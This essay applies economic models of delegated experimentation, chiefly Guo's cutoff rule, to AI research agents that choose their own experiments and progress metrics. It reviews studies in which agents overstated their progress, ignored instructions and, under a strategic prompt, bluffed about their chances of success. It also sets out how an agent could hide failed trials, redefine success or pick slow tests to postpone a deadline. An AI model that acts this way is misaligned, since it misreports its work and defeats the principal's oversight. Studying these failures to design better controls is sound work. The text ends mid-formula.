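# Research agents that choose their own experiments and progress metrics

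## The standard model: one fixed experiment and a decision when to stop

Delegated experimentation is the problem of paying someone else to find out whether a project will work. The principal is the person or organisation that pays for the research and wants a true answer at reasonable cost. The agent does the work, usually knows more about it than the principal, and may have its own reasons to want it to continue. Economists study this problem mostly with firms, inventors and grant-givers in mind, but the agent can also be a research agent, meaning an AI system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and reports results with little human direction.

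*Contracts for Experimentation*, by Halac, Kartik and Liu, introduces the subject with an example in which Netflix hires a firm to make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. At first, nobody knows whether this is possible in the time available. The firm knows better than Netflix whether it suits the job, and Netflix cannot observe how much effort the firm puts in. Suppose Netflix uses a research agent instead. It gives the agent one idea to test (say, a new way of weighing what a viewer watched last week), some computing time, and the 10% target. Each day the agent trains and tests another variant. Each evening, until a variant reaches the target, Netflix decides whether another day is worth paying for.

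In the standard model, the only open question is when to stop. The idea and the test are fixed, the company sees each day's result, and the meaning of a 10% result doesn't change. A real research agent might also pick the idea, design the tests and decide what to report as progress. Keeping these fixed isolates how much trouble a disagreement about stopping can cause by itself.

### The one-armed bandit

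The model takes its name from the slot machine. A player can keep pulling the arm of a machine that may or may not pay out, or leave and do something with a known return. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) traces to Keller, Rady and Cripps a version in which a bad machine never pays and a good one pays at random moments, following a Poisson process with a constant average rate λ. For the streaming company, a good idea eventually yields a variant that meets the target, and a bad idea never does, however many variants the agent tries.

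One success therefore settles the matter. Silence doesn't, but it is still evidence. Write p0 for the probability, at the start, that the idea is good. If it is good, the chance of seeing nothing for t days is e^(-λt); if it is bad, the chance is 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the idea is good after t silent days:

p(t) = p0·e^(-λt) / (p0·e^(-λt) + 1 - p0)

The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that the idea is good, p/(1 - p), start at p0/(1 - p0), and t days without a success multiply them by e^(-λt). They shrink by the same proportion every day but never reach zero, so no amount of failure proves the idea bad. Someone has to decide when the remaining chance is too small to justify continuing.

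Whether a lack of news is discouraging depends on the kind of experiment. Hörner and Skrzypacz also describe "bad news" models, in which the random events are breakdowns that happen only to a bad project. In these models, the belief that the project is good rises while nothing happens, and work continues until a breakdown occurs.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The idea has an even chance of being good, so p0 = 0.5. A good idea produces a success at a rate of λ = 0.1 a day, or once every ten days on average. A day's work costs 1. The first success ends the project and is worth 40 to the company and 80 to the agent. Neither the company nor the agent discounts the future.

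One more day brings a success with probability of about 0.1·p, so the company should pay for it as long as 0.1·p·40 is more than 1, which means p above 0.25. The agent weighs the same daily cost against a larger prize and wants to continue until p falls to 0.125. These two numbers are their belief thresholds, the probabilities of a good project below which each prefers to stop. Looking one day ahead is enough here because the belief only falls while there is no success, so if a day isn't worth its cost now, later days won't be either. Starting from even odds, the belief reaches 0.25 after about 11.0 days without a success and 0.125 after about 19.5.

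An agent that chooses when to stop works about 8.5 days longer than the company would like. It has a bias toward continuing, meaning that it gains more than the company from further work and so prefers to stop later. If the project is still alive on day 11, the extra days bring a success one time in seven, which is part of why the bias is hard to argue against. That chance is worth 5.7 to the company, but the extra days cost it 7.8 on average. On the first day, the company expects to gain 4.5 from the project if it controls the stopping date and 3.1 if the agent does.

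If the company knew everything the agent knows, the cure would be trivial. It would write "stop on day 11" into the contract.

### Guo's cutoff rule

The difficulty starts when the agent knows something about the idea that the company, or principal, doesn't. Guo (2016) models this case in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*. Before work begins, the agent has a private prior, θ, which is its own probability that the project is good. The principal knows only how such priors are distributed. The agent then divides a fixed flow of resources between the risky project and a safe task with a known return, and the principal sees both the division and every success. She cannot pay the agent for results and can only restrict what it may do.

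What separates the two parties is a single number for each, which Guo calls the benefit-cost ratio, η = (λh - s)/s, where h is the value of a success to that party and s is the return on the safe task. The agent's ratio is the higher one. Guo suggests several reasons why it might be: the principal's resources may be costly to her, the project may be one of her many responsibilities, or the agent's career may gain from a success. Left alone, each party would work on the project until the belief fell to

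p* = r / (r + (λ + r)·η)

where r is the discount rate, so the party with the higher ratio holds out to a lower belief. In the streaming example the ratios are 3 for the company and 7 for the agent, and the thresholds there are simply 1/(1 + η). Guo's are lower for the same ratios because a success in her model doesn't end the work. It reveals a project that will go on paying, and that prospect makes a doubtful project worth a longer trial.

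If the company asked the agent for its prior and promised to stop on the day that is best for the company given that prior, the agent would exaggerate. For example, an agent with a true prior of 0.5 wants 19.5 days, and it can get exactly that by reporting 0.7. Every agent below the top of the range has a reason to report a higher prior than its true one, so the company can't take the reports at face value.

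Guo makes the problem tractable by showing that any policy affects the two parties' payoffs only through two numbers: the expected discounted resources it puts into the project if the project is good (w1), and the same quantity if it is bad (w0). Up to an additive constant and a scale factor, a party's payoff is θ·η·w1 - (1 - θ)·w0. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point in a plane, and the principal chooses which points the agent may pick from.

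The principal sets a cutoff, θ*, on the agent's prior. An agent with a prior at or below θ* chooses for itself, while an agent with a higher prior must act as if its prior were θ*, and so stops sooner than it wants to. The cutoff is the lowest value at which the principal, knowing only that the agent's prior is at least that value, would make the same choice as an agent with exactly that prior.

We can apply the rule to the streaming example if we assume that the company doesn't know the agent's prior and regards every value between 0.2 and 0.8 as equally likely. Guo's definition then gives θ* ≈ 0.383 and a deadline of 14.7 days. The table shows stopping times in days, calculated from this illustrative example and assuming no success.

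| Agent's prior | Company's preferred stop | Agent's preferred stop | Stop under the rule | Result for the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0 (never start) | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 days too long |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 days too long |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 19.5 | 14.7 | 3.7 days too long |
| 0.7 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 14.7 | 4.8 days too short |
| 0.8 | 24.8 | 33.3 | 14.7 | 10.2 days too short |

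This is the pattern Guo proves for her model. Pessimistic agents over-experiment because the rule leaves them free to follow their bias. The most optimistic agents under-experiment because the deadline that restrains agents with middling priors also stops them. The second error can be large. An agent that began with a prior of 0.8 still has a 48% chance of holding a good idea when the company shuts it down on day 14.7. The company can't distinguish it from an agent that began at 0.4, whose idea by then has only a 13% chance of being good.

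Even so, the company does better with the cutoff rule. Averaged over all possible priors, it expects 4.43 if it leaves the agent entirely free, 4.51 if it imposes a flat 11-day stop that ignores what the agent knows, and 4.85 under the cutoff rule. It would get about 5.8 if it could read the agent's prior directly. The rule does better than the flat stop because it lets a pessimistic agent quit early, so the company benefits from that pessimism without having to ask about it.

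Guo proves that nothing beats the cutoff rule when the following holds for every prior up to θ*:

η_agent / (η_agent - η_principal) ≥ (3θ - 1) - (f′(θ)/f(θ))·θ(1 - θ)

Here f is the density of priors and f′ is its slope. The left side is always above 1 and grows as the two parties' interests converge. The right side becomes large where the density falls steeply, so the condition is most likely to fail when the bias is strong and priors thin out quickly below θ*. With ratios of 3 and 7 and evenly spread priors, the condition holds comfortably, since the left side is 1.75 and the right side stays below 0.15. However, her theorem is for a set-up with discounting and repeated successes, and the example uses only the rule from it.

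### A deadline that moves

In practice the principal doesn't need to ask the agent anything or mention priors. She starts a notional belief at θ*, lowers it by Bayes' rule while nothing happens, and requires the agent to stop when that belief reaches the agent's own threshold. In the example, the notional belief starts at 0.383 and reaches 0.125 on day 14.7. The agent may stop at any time before then. The calculation tracks the resources put into the project as well as the days elapsed, so an agent that openly slows down gains no extra evidence-free time. The notional belief falls more slowly, but only because less work has been done.

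When only good projects can succeed, the first success raises the notional belief to 1 and removes the deadline. Guo extends the result to cases in which bad projects also succeed occasionally. In those cases, each success moves the deadline later, and time without a success brings it closer. For example, suppose that a good idea yields small improvements at a rate of 0.1 a day and a bad one at 0.05. One improvement doubles the odds that the idea is good, and about 13.9 days without one halve them, so each improvement gives the agent about two more weeks.

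Guo advises that a project should continue only on demonstrated successes, and that the agent should have full flexibility until the deadline. Her example is Google Wave, a heavily publicised and well-funded product that Google cancelled in August 2010 after it missed the goal company executives had set.

A principal who announces a deadline may prefer to carry on when it arrives, and an agent who foresees this will ignore the announcement. The usual remedy is commitment, the ability to bind oneself to a rule in advance. Guo shows that her principal doesn't need it, because the cutoff rule is time-consistent: after any history that can arise under the rule, the principal still finds it optimal to follow it.

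To see why, suppose the agent in the example has not succeeded by day 11. Any agent with a prior below 0.3 has already quit, so the company can infer that this one started with a prior between 0.3 and 0.8, or 0.55 on average. Eleven days without a success lower that average to about 0.29, which is still above the company's threshold of 0.25, so the company is willing to continue. By day 14.7 only agents with priors above 0.383 remain, and the average chance that their ideas are good has fallen to exactly 0.25. The company therefore wants to stop on the same day the rule requires it. It also doesn't want to revive a project that an agent has dropped early, because by then the agent puts the chance of success at half the company's threshold.

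This result depends on the direction of the bias, and Hörner and Skrzypacz explain why. When an agent that likes to continue finally stops, the principal learns that she should have stopped earlier, but it is too late to act on that. An agent that likes to stop early reveals its information while the principal can still use it against the agent by making it continue. Guo finds that with this opposite bias the optimal contract is no longer time-consistent, so the principal would have to commit to it in advance. Anyone who wants to use the cutoff rule on a research agent should therefore first find out whether the agent prefers to stop too late or too early.

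### Hidden effort and private results

Guo's principal sees the work and its results, while two other models each hide part of this. In *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016), the principal cannot see the agent's effort or ability but can pay it. The agent has no interest in success for its own sake, so the principal has to offer a bonus for success to make it work in each period. In the contract for a low-ability agent, the bonus must rise over time, because an agent that keeps failing grows pessimistic and needs a larger reward to keep trying. But if the bonus rises too sharply, the agent can put off its effort until the bonus is larger. The most profitable contracts typically have the able agent work for the efficient length of time and the less able one stop too early. This distortion arises only when both effort and ability are hidden. The efficient stopping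 date may be later or earlier for a more able agent, because it is more likely to succeed on any given day if the project is good, but its failures are also stronger evidence that the project is bad.

*Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021) studies an agent whose results are private. Its bias is the opposite of that of Guo's agent. It wants to invest in a project at once, while the principal wants to wait for good news. If a claim of good news triggered immediate investment, the agent would make the claim on the first day. The principal therefore has to respond to good news with a delay, and the delay has to shrink as time passes. In the paper's example, good news reported today leads to investment in five days, and good news reported tomorrow leads to investment four and a half days after that. Another day of learning then postpones investment by only half a day, so the agent is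 willing to report honestly. The drawback is that the principal delays projects that both sides know to be good. This never happens in Guo's model, where a conclusive success is public and both parties act on it at once. The principal may even prefer to set a date on which she invests without any good news, because the longer she wants the agent to go on learning, the longer all the earlier delays have to be.

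### What the cutoff rule takes for granted

Hidden effort and private results complicate the stopping decision, but in all of these models someone else defines the agent's experiment. The cutoff rule depends mainly on the assumptions that both parties know what the experiment is, the principal sees every trial, and the principal defines success. A firm under contract can sometimes get around one of these assumptions, but a research agent that plans, runs and writes up its own work could break all three.

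If the company knows the experiment, it knows λ and can convert a belief threshold into a deadline. It can set its limit at 14.7 days because it knows that a good idea would succeed about once in ten days. If the agent can substitute a slower experiment, two weeks without a success are much weaker evidence against the idea than the company thinks, and the deadline no longer falls when the belief reaches the threshold. The threshold may still be sound, but the company can't tell when the project has reached it. Economists have begun to relax the assumption that the experiment is fixed. *Delegation of Learning from Multiple Sources of Information* (Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova, 2024) models a biased expert who learns from two alternative sources while the principal keeps the right to end the learning and make the decision herself. That right helps her when their preferences are far apart,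 but it may hurt her when they are close. So the power to stop the work, which is the only safeguard in Guo's model, is not always worth having when the agent can choose where to look.

The principal can learn from a lack of success because it sees every trial. The notional belief falls because the principal counts the days on which the agent tried and failed. If the agent can run trials in secret and show only the ones that went well, the principal doesn't count the hidden failures. It then applies Bayes' rule correctly to an incomplete record, so its belief is too high and the agent keeps its freedom for longer than the full record would justify.

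The definition of success is the most important part of the rule, because only a success moves the deadline back. In Guo's model the agent values a success more than the principal does, but it doesn't decide what counts as one. The same is true in the streaming example as long as the company measures the 10% itself, on viewing data it chooses. If the agent picks the measure, or reports an intermediate gain as a success, it can extend the deadline whenever one approaches. This is worse than a wrong λ or a hidden failure, which put the deadline on the wrong day, because it effectively removes the deadline.

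## Whether AI research agents are biased toward continuing

Guo's cutoff rule protects a principal from an agent that gains more from further work than the principal does. For a firm or an inventor, that gain can be fees, career advancement or the next grant. An AI system has no wage or career, so a bias toward continuing would need another source, and it may not exist. An agent without the bias could still choose poor experiments or misleading progress metrics, but it would have no reason to use them to postpone a deadline.

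In the models, a preference describes an agent's choices, so software can have a bias toward continuing whether or not it has desires in the human sense.

### Possible sources of the bias

Training is one possible cause of a bias toward continuing. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) note in *The Confidence Game* that developers routinely tune models on human feedback, and that earlier research has linked such tuning to manipulative, deceptive and sycophantic behaviour. They argue that a model could therefore acquire a motive to raise revenue or engagement that no one designed. Such a motive could plausibly lead a research agent to favour continuing, but the behaviours they cite are not cases of an agent prolonging research.

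The vendor's revenue could also bias an agent toward continuing. In Arghal and colleagues' model, the agent collects a fee each time a user hands it a task, whether or not it succeeds. A vendor that charges by the amount of computation has a similar interest in long runs. However, this interest affects the research only if it influences the agent's training or instructions, and Arghal and colleagues assume the motive rather than document it in any vendor's product.

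Instructions to continue are better documented. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in a loop. If the agent stopped with time and money left, another instance of the model reviewed its draft paper, and the loop restarted the agent with that review. They also quote a note from the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives agents a fixed time to improve small language models. The note says that someone manually prompted the GPT-5.5 agent to continue each time it stopped early.

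Both arrangements guard against an agent that stops too early, which is the opposite of the bias in Guo's model. Someone who saw only the finished runs wouldn't know this, because the agent would appear to have worked until its budget was gone.

### Agents that stopped with money left

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do open-ended research, and their logs also record when the agents stopped and what resources they had left. The researchers used the central questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers, and the people who wrote them knew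 the questions well enough to judge its work in detail.

For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, separate credit for GPU experiments, and web access. It could check its remaining time and money at any moment, and it could send drafts to AI reviewers. At the end, the original authors reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

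The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering on their own, including running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments, to conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and to the writing.

Neither agent used half of its $3,000. The personality-traits agent spent just over a third and the detector agent about 40%, although the researchers had encouraged both to spend the rest. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

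At the original deadline of 120 hours, the agents had submitted drafts rated "Weak Reject" in their own reviews, along with a list of what they would do with more time. The researchers gave them another 24 hours. The agents probably didn't write the list to get an extension, since both already had money they weren't using. Both still had unused money when the extension ended, including 59% of the detector agent's model budget.

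Within the project, however, the agents persisted with the wrong things. Both gave up their most ambitious aims in the first ten hours. The personality-traits agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, based on small tests. It spent most of the remaining time defending the negative result that no detector of the kind requested could beat simpler methods. Ten rounds of AI review ended in weak rejections. The agent responded by adding caveats and robustness checks, and never went back to look for a new approach.

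The agents abandoned the promising ideas too soon and stayed too long with a weak one. The standard model can't describe this pattern because it has only one risky project. A principal who looked only at total hours or spending would have missed both errors.

These agents got no extra reward for a longer run, and Kirgis and colleagues don't suggest that the agents were trying to prolong it. They attribute the unused budgets to a poor sense of how much an agent can do in an hour. They disagree about why the agents stuck to weak directions. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents committed to an early conclusion and couldn't use the feedback that contradicted it.

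The set-up may also have contributed. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have pushed the detector agent toward its negative result. Some of the agents' apparent stubbornness could therefore be compliance with instructions. However, the agents didn't follow instructions reliably. They acknowledged rules about how long to explore and later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the page limit, so telling an agent to keep working doesn't guarantee that it will.

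The logs also contain evidence against a hidden motive. Kirgis and colleagues read the model's outputs and the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents began with claims that would have been more appealing and dropped them when the tests failed. I would expect an agent trying to keep a project going to hold on to those claims as long as it could.

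The researchers also reran the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, inside the restarting loop described above. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of its time moving between hypotheses, and most of the money was gone by the time it began to scale up a candidate solution. Because the loop would have restarted it after any early stop, we can't infer from its spending how long the model would have worked unprompted. The run does show that research agents don't always leave part of their budget unspent, as they did in the first two runs.

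The evidence is thin, coming from only two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. A software fault forced the agents in the main runs to restart several times and lose some of their memory, though the researchers doubt that this affected the outcome. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. That may have lowered the grades, but it doesn't affect the spending records, which matter more here. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose that this may have influenced the design and interpretation. I think the results are enough to reject the idea that research agents are always biased toward continuing, but not to establish that they are usually biased toward stopping early.

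### Hours spent on dead ends

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) provides more runs, on tasks with a clearer score. The researchers took five prize-winning or highlighted conference papers from 2025 and removed the method each paper had proposed, leaving the data, the scoring code and the older methods it had set out to beat. An agent running GPT-5 had to invent a better method. It attempted each task three times, with a limit of 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt, and could stop early by submitting. It beat the strongest older method in one of the 15 runs.

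The scores levelled off after about nine hours, and the agent spent most of its remaining effort on retries, debugging and experiments much like the ones it had already run. The researchers then gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results didn't improve.

The standard model assumes that a good idea succeeds at a constant rate λ for as long as the agent works on it. That assumption fails if the agent loses track of its own experiments as a run gets longer, which is how Garikaparthi and colleagues interpret the plateau. The rate then falls even when the idea is good, so another hour of work is worth less than the model predicts, and an hour without success is weaker evidence against the idea.

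Some of the wasted time came from agents not noticing that something had failed. In one run with Anthropic's Claude Code, a training job crashed, and its log stopped updating at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the log at least six times between 8:46 and 10:13 that evening and found the same timestamp and file size each time. It remarked that the timestamp was stuck, but guessed that the computer was buffering the output and kept waiting.

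The same kind of mistake can also make an agent stop too soon. In another run, the agent started three training jobs in parallel, saw that their logs were empty, concluded that the jobs had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. These agents misread their experiments in ways that led them both to continue too long and to stop too soon, whereas a bias toward continuing should produce mostly the first kind of error.

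Overconfidence is harder to classify. For one run, the researchers gave the agent a short description of the idea behind the withheld method, which was to generate artificial experience for a learning system. The agent's generator never produced any. Yet late in the run the agent wrote that its "pipeline is in strong state", when its average score was about 17 and the older method's was 3,395. A principal who relied on that message would have extended the run, just as she would have after a deliberate exaggeration. The hypothesis was also good, since it had worked for the method's human authors. The agent's test of it was broken, so the lack of results was not evidence against the idea.

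The agents also explored less than they appeared to. On a task about teaching a model new categories without losing old ones, more than 20 runs produced essentially the same method under different names. Garikaparthi and colleagues think that agents settle on one approach early, often influenced by the code they start with, and then adjust its details. When results are poor, the agents attribute them to the settings or the length of training rather than to the approach.

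But persistence sometimes helps. In the one successful run, the agent made a series of targeted changes, tracked the results and ended with 0.589 on one of the task's main measures, compared with 0.463 for the published method. A principal who stopped every agent at the first sign of repetition might have lost that result. All of this evidence comes from GPT-5 and models of a similar generation, so newer agents may recognize an unproductive run sooner.

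### What happens when the prompt supplies a motive

In these two studies, the agents had nothing obvious to gain from more work. Arghal and colleagues instead gave a language model a stated interest in getting work and measured how this affected its reports.

Their game has two rounds. In each, a user has a task worth 1.00 to her. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.50, which always works, or pay the agent 0.10 to try, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows whether the task is easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance, and it reports one of these two numbers. If the user could trust the report, she would delegate whenever the chance of success was above 60%, because her expected gain after paying the agent would then exceed the 0.50 she gets by doing the task herself.

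An agent with a hard task can tell the truth and lose the fee, or bluff and collect it. If it bluffs, it will probably fail at the task, and the user may then distrust it in the second round. Suppose the agent loses the second fee if and only if it fails in the first round. If the first round has weight δ in its total payoff and the second has weight 1 - δ, bluffing gives the higher payoff when δ > 0.85·(1 - δ), or δ above about 0.46.

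Arghal and colleagues prove that full honesty can't be an equilibrium of this game. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic agent would then lose nothing by bluffing, so it would start to bluff.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b played the agent and wrote 4,000 reports, covering 100 combinations of δ and the user's opinion of the agent. It claimed the high chance of success on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. The prompt stated the true chance each time, so ignorance can't explain the difference.

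The model also responded to the payoffs, though imperfectly. Its bluffing rate barely changed while δ was below 0.46 and rose by 12 to 16 percentage points above it. Where a strategic agent should, in theory, always bluff, the model bluffed about 72% of the time when the first round carried the most weight. It underestimated how readily the user would delegate. It nearly always chose the report with the higher payoff by its own estimates.

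A further test used real multiple-choice maths questions and let the model judge its own chances. Asked directly, it gave an average confidence of 82.2% and got 72.6% right, so it was overconfident by 9.6 percentage points. Inside the game, its overconfidence doubled to 19.2 points. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the average difference in confidence between them fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

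These results don't show that the model has such a motive of its own. The prompt told it to maximise its payoff, called it "STRATEGIC", and explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The experiments also covered only one model. It kept overstating its chances on hard tasks across six versions of the prompt, but the wording changed which features of the game affected how often it did so.

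Winning a task is also different from prolonging one. The closest link to research is the request for more time, which Guo's agent would support by exaggerating its prior. The experiments suggest that a language model can exaggerate in this way when its instructions make it worthwhile. They don't test whether a model would keep a failing project going for weeks, or run uninformative experiments to hide the failure.

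### Telling motive, error and instruction apart

An agent that works too long may gain from continuing, may have failed to notice that its line of work will not succeed, or may be following an instruction. In the streaming example, all three causes lead to similar stopping times. With even odds at the start, the company wants to stop on day 11, and the agent that values a success at 80 rather than the company's 40 stops on day 19.5. An agent that shares the company's preferences but overlooks half of its failures stops on day 22. A third agent shares the company's preferences and counts its failures correctly, but has instructions to work for 20 days.

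The company can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. The table gives the day each agent would stop, calculated from this example and assuming no success.

| Why the agent works on | No change | It sees a full record of its failures | A success is worth 40 to it | The 20-day instruction is removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It values a success at 80 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 19.5 |
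| It overlooks half of its failures | 22.0 | 11.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| It must work for 20 days | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 11.0 |

Guo's results depend on the first kind of agent, which has a reason to exaggerate its prior. If the agent only miscounts its failures, the company can ask for the prior, count the failures itself and set the best deadline for that prior. This serves the company better than the cutoff rule, but it requires the agent's prior to be accurate as well as honest, and the overconfidence in ResearchGym is a reason to doubt its accuracy.

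Instructions cause a different problem. An agent told never to stop behaves as if its belief threshold were zero. It never quits early, however pessimistic it is, so the company learns nothing from seeing it still at work. The cutoff rule then has no advantage over a flat 11-day deadline. The company can fix this by changing the instruction, if it wrote the instruction or can see it. If a vendor wrote it to increase usage, the bias is the vendor's, and the company has a conflict of interest with the vendor even if the model has no preference of its own.

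An instruction can also give the agent a reason to misreport, as "Maximise the number of days the company funds" does and "Work for 20 days" does not. The Confidence Game experiments suggest that a model may act on such a reason. The formal results apply whether the goal came from training or from a prompt, as long as the agent pursues it consistently and adjusts its reports to serve it.

The early stopping that Kirgis and colleagues saw is probably an error too. If it were instead a stable preference, the principal would have to commit to her policy in advance, for example by setting up a loop that restarts the agent automatically.

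I don't think the evidence so far shows that AI research agents are normally biased toward continuing. Errors and instructions explain most of the wasted work in these studies. But neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Garikaparthi and colleagues varied what an agent stood to gain from another day, so their results can't show whether that gain motivated it to continue. A direct test would be to give the same agent the same record of failures under different funding rules and check whether its stated chance of success rises when a higher estimate would get it more time.

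## Choosing experiments that delay the verdict

An agent that chooses its own tests can prolong a bad project while reporting every result truthfully, by picking a test that takes a long time to show that the project is bad.

The numbers in this example are invented. The streaming company's agent has built a recommendation method that looks good so far but may fail for many kinds of viewer. Each day the agent can test the method on a broad sample of viewers or on a narrow sample of viewers much like those it has already studied. The broad test exposes a bad method at a rate of 0.2 a day, and the narrow test does so at a rate of 0.05 a day. Neither test ever makes a good method look bad. The company sees every result and keeps paying until one shows that the method is bad.

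A bad method survives for 5 days on average under the broad test and for 20 under the narrow one. By choosing the narrow sample, the agent keeps a bad method going for an average of 15 extra days, while correctly reporting on each of them that nothing has gone wrong.

The narrow test is also worse when the method is good, because the only evidence is then the absence of bad news, which is weak evidence under the narrow test. Starting from even odds, the company needs 11 days without bad news to become 90% sure that the method is good under the broad test, and 44 under the narrow one. After ten such days, it should be 88% sure under the broad test and 62% sure under the narrow one, so a company that mistakes the narrow test for the broad one will be far too confident.

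A deadline only partly helps. Stopping the tests after ten days limits what the company spends, but by then the broad test has caught 86% of bad methods and the narrow test only 39%.

The company could fix this by requiring the broad test, but only if it knows which test is more informative and can make funding depend on which one the agent uses. Economists have studied the case where a principal knows which test is more informative but can't tie funding to the agent's choice.

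### Slowing down in full view

Kuvalekar and Lipnowski (2020), in *Job Insecurity*, model a worker on a fixed wage. Neither he nor the firm knows whether he suits the job. At every moment he chooses an action, A, between a minimum and a maximum. A higher action produces more if he suits the job, and it costs him nothing. The firm sees both the action and the output, so the two sides always agree on the probability p that he suits the job. The firm's only decision is whether to keep him. Its profit, X, changes according to

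dX = (θA - c)dt + σdB

where θ is 1 if he suits the job and 0 if he doesn't, c is the cost of employing him, and σdB is random noise. A higher action makes the two cases easier to tell apart. Evidence builds up in proportion to A², so tripling the action yields as much evidence in one day as the lower action yields in nine.

The worker cares only about staying employed. Whenever his job is safe, he chooses the lowest action, even though the highest one takes no extra effort and the firm prefers it. His wage is fixed, so good news gains him little, while enough bad news would get him fired. A promise to keep him would remove the problem, but the firm can't make a believable one, because it would want to break it as soon as it expected to lose money on him.

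Kuvalekar and Lipnowski prove this using v(p), the worker's expected future employment at belief p, discounted for delay. As long as he might lose his job one day, v(p) is lower than it would be in a permanent job, so it must fall on average while he collects his wage. The belief p doesn't rise or fall on average, because Bayesian updating has no predictable direction. So v(p) can only fall on average if a drop in p lowers it by more than an equal rise increases it. The worker therefore wants p to move as little as possible, and the lowest action moves it least.

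The worker slows down before he is in immediate danger of being fired. The equilibrium has three ranges of the belief p. When p is high, the firm never fires him and he chooses the lowest action. When p is in the middle, the firm fires him at random moments and he chooses a higher action, just high enough to cover his cost. When p is low, the firm fires him at once.

To illustrate the size of the loss, suppose that c is 1, the lowest action is 2 and the highest is 6. These values are invented, but the noise and the discount rate are both 1, as in the paper. By the paper's equations, the safe range is then above p = 0.211 and the middle range is between 0.167 and 0.211. Just inside the safe range, the worker produces 0.42 per period on average, less than half of what he costs the firm. The firm keeps him only because he may still turn out to suit the job. Just below 0.211, he raises his action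 from 2 to about 4.7 and breaks even. This is why the paper finds that workers are least productive when their jobs are moderately secure.

At even odds, the worker is safe and produces 1 per period on average, although he could produce 3. The firm's expected profit is 0.23. It would be 2.37 if the firm could dictate the highest action and still fire him. It would be 2.00 if the firm could commit to never firing him, because he would then have no reason to hide anything and would be willing to choose the highest action. In this example, the power to fire is worth much less than the information and output the firm loses by having it. Whatever the numbers, the firm's equilibrium profit is exactly what it would be if the worker always chose the lowest action.

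The promise works only because the high action takes the worker no extra effort. If it did, he would have no reason to choose it once his job was guaranteed. A guaranteed budget therefore removes an agent's motive to slow down, but doesn't motivate it to work faster.

Rewards for good news can supply that motive. In one extension, the firm promotes the worker when p reaches a set level. If the promotion is worth more to him than his current job, he chooses the highest action as p nears that level, because he now wants the belief to move. He doesn't do this if the promotion only makes his current position permanent at the same wage.

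The mechanism also doesn't require the worker to be lazy. In a more general version, he divides his time among several activities, and in the safe range he picks the mix with the lowest signal-to-noise ratio. An agent could similarly delay the verdict by running many small, noisy pilot studies while looking very busy.

However, Kuvalekar and Lipnowski rule out contracts, and the firm in their model decides whether to fire the worker based only on the belief p. If the firm could commit to firing the worker the moment he chose anything but the highest action, he would choose the highest action. A company can give a research agent such a rule, for example "use the broad sample or the funding ends." I think knowing what to write in the rule is harder. The firm in the model knows exactly how informative each action is, but a company that hires an agent for its expertise often won't know how informative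 a proposed test is and may have to ask the agent.

### When the power to stop changes the search

The slow worker wants to keep his job, but an expert can also search for too long because he favours one answer, as in the model by Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova. They find that the threat of stopping the search can make it longer, and that a principal can be worse off for keeping the right to end it.

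Suppose the streaming company has to decide whether to launch a method or shelve it, and an expert investigates. The method either works (state A) or fails (state B). The expert can consult source A, which can prove that the method works, and source B, which can prove that it fails. If the method works, source A produces its proof at a rate equal to the share of attention the expert gives it. If the method fails, source A produces nothing. Source B does the same for failure. The company sees where the expert looks and what he finds, but it can't tell him where to look.

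Both sides want to launch a method that works and shelve one that fails, but the expert leans toward launching. The size of the disagreement is Δ. The company's payoffs are:

- 1 for launching a method that works, and -1 for launching one that fails
- 1 + Δ for shelving a method that fails, and -1 + Δ for shelving one that works

The expert's payoffs are the mirror image, with an extra Δ for launching. The only drawback of learning is that it delays payoffs, which both sides discount at the rate r.

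Let p be the probability that the method works and α the share of attention on source A. While neither source produces anything, the belief changes according to

dp/dt = -(2α - 1)·p·(1 - p)

If the expert looks only at source A, α is 1 and p falls as long as no proof of success appears. If he looks only at source B, p rises. If he splits his attention equally, p doesn't change. He could then search for a long time, report honestly that he had found nothing, and leave the company as unsure as when he began. A company waiting for its belief to cross a threshold would have no reason to stop until one of the sources produced a proof.

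The equations apply to discount rates at which the expert never wants to split his attention. There, he looks for evidence against whatever he currently thinks more likely. When p is low he consults source A, and when p is high he consults source B. Without a proof, his belief drifts further in the direction it already leaned, until he is sure enough to decide. If the company can't interfere, he shelves the method when p falls to

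r / (2(1 + r) + Δ)

and launches it when p rises to

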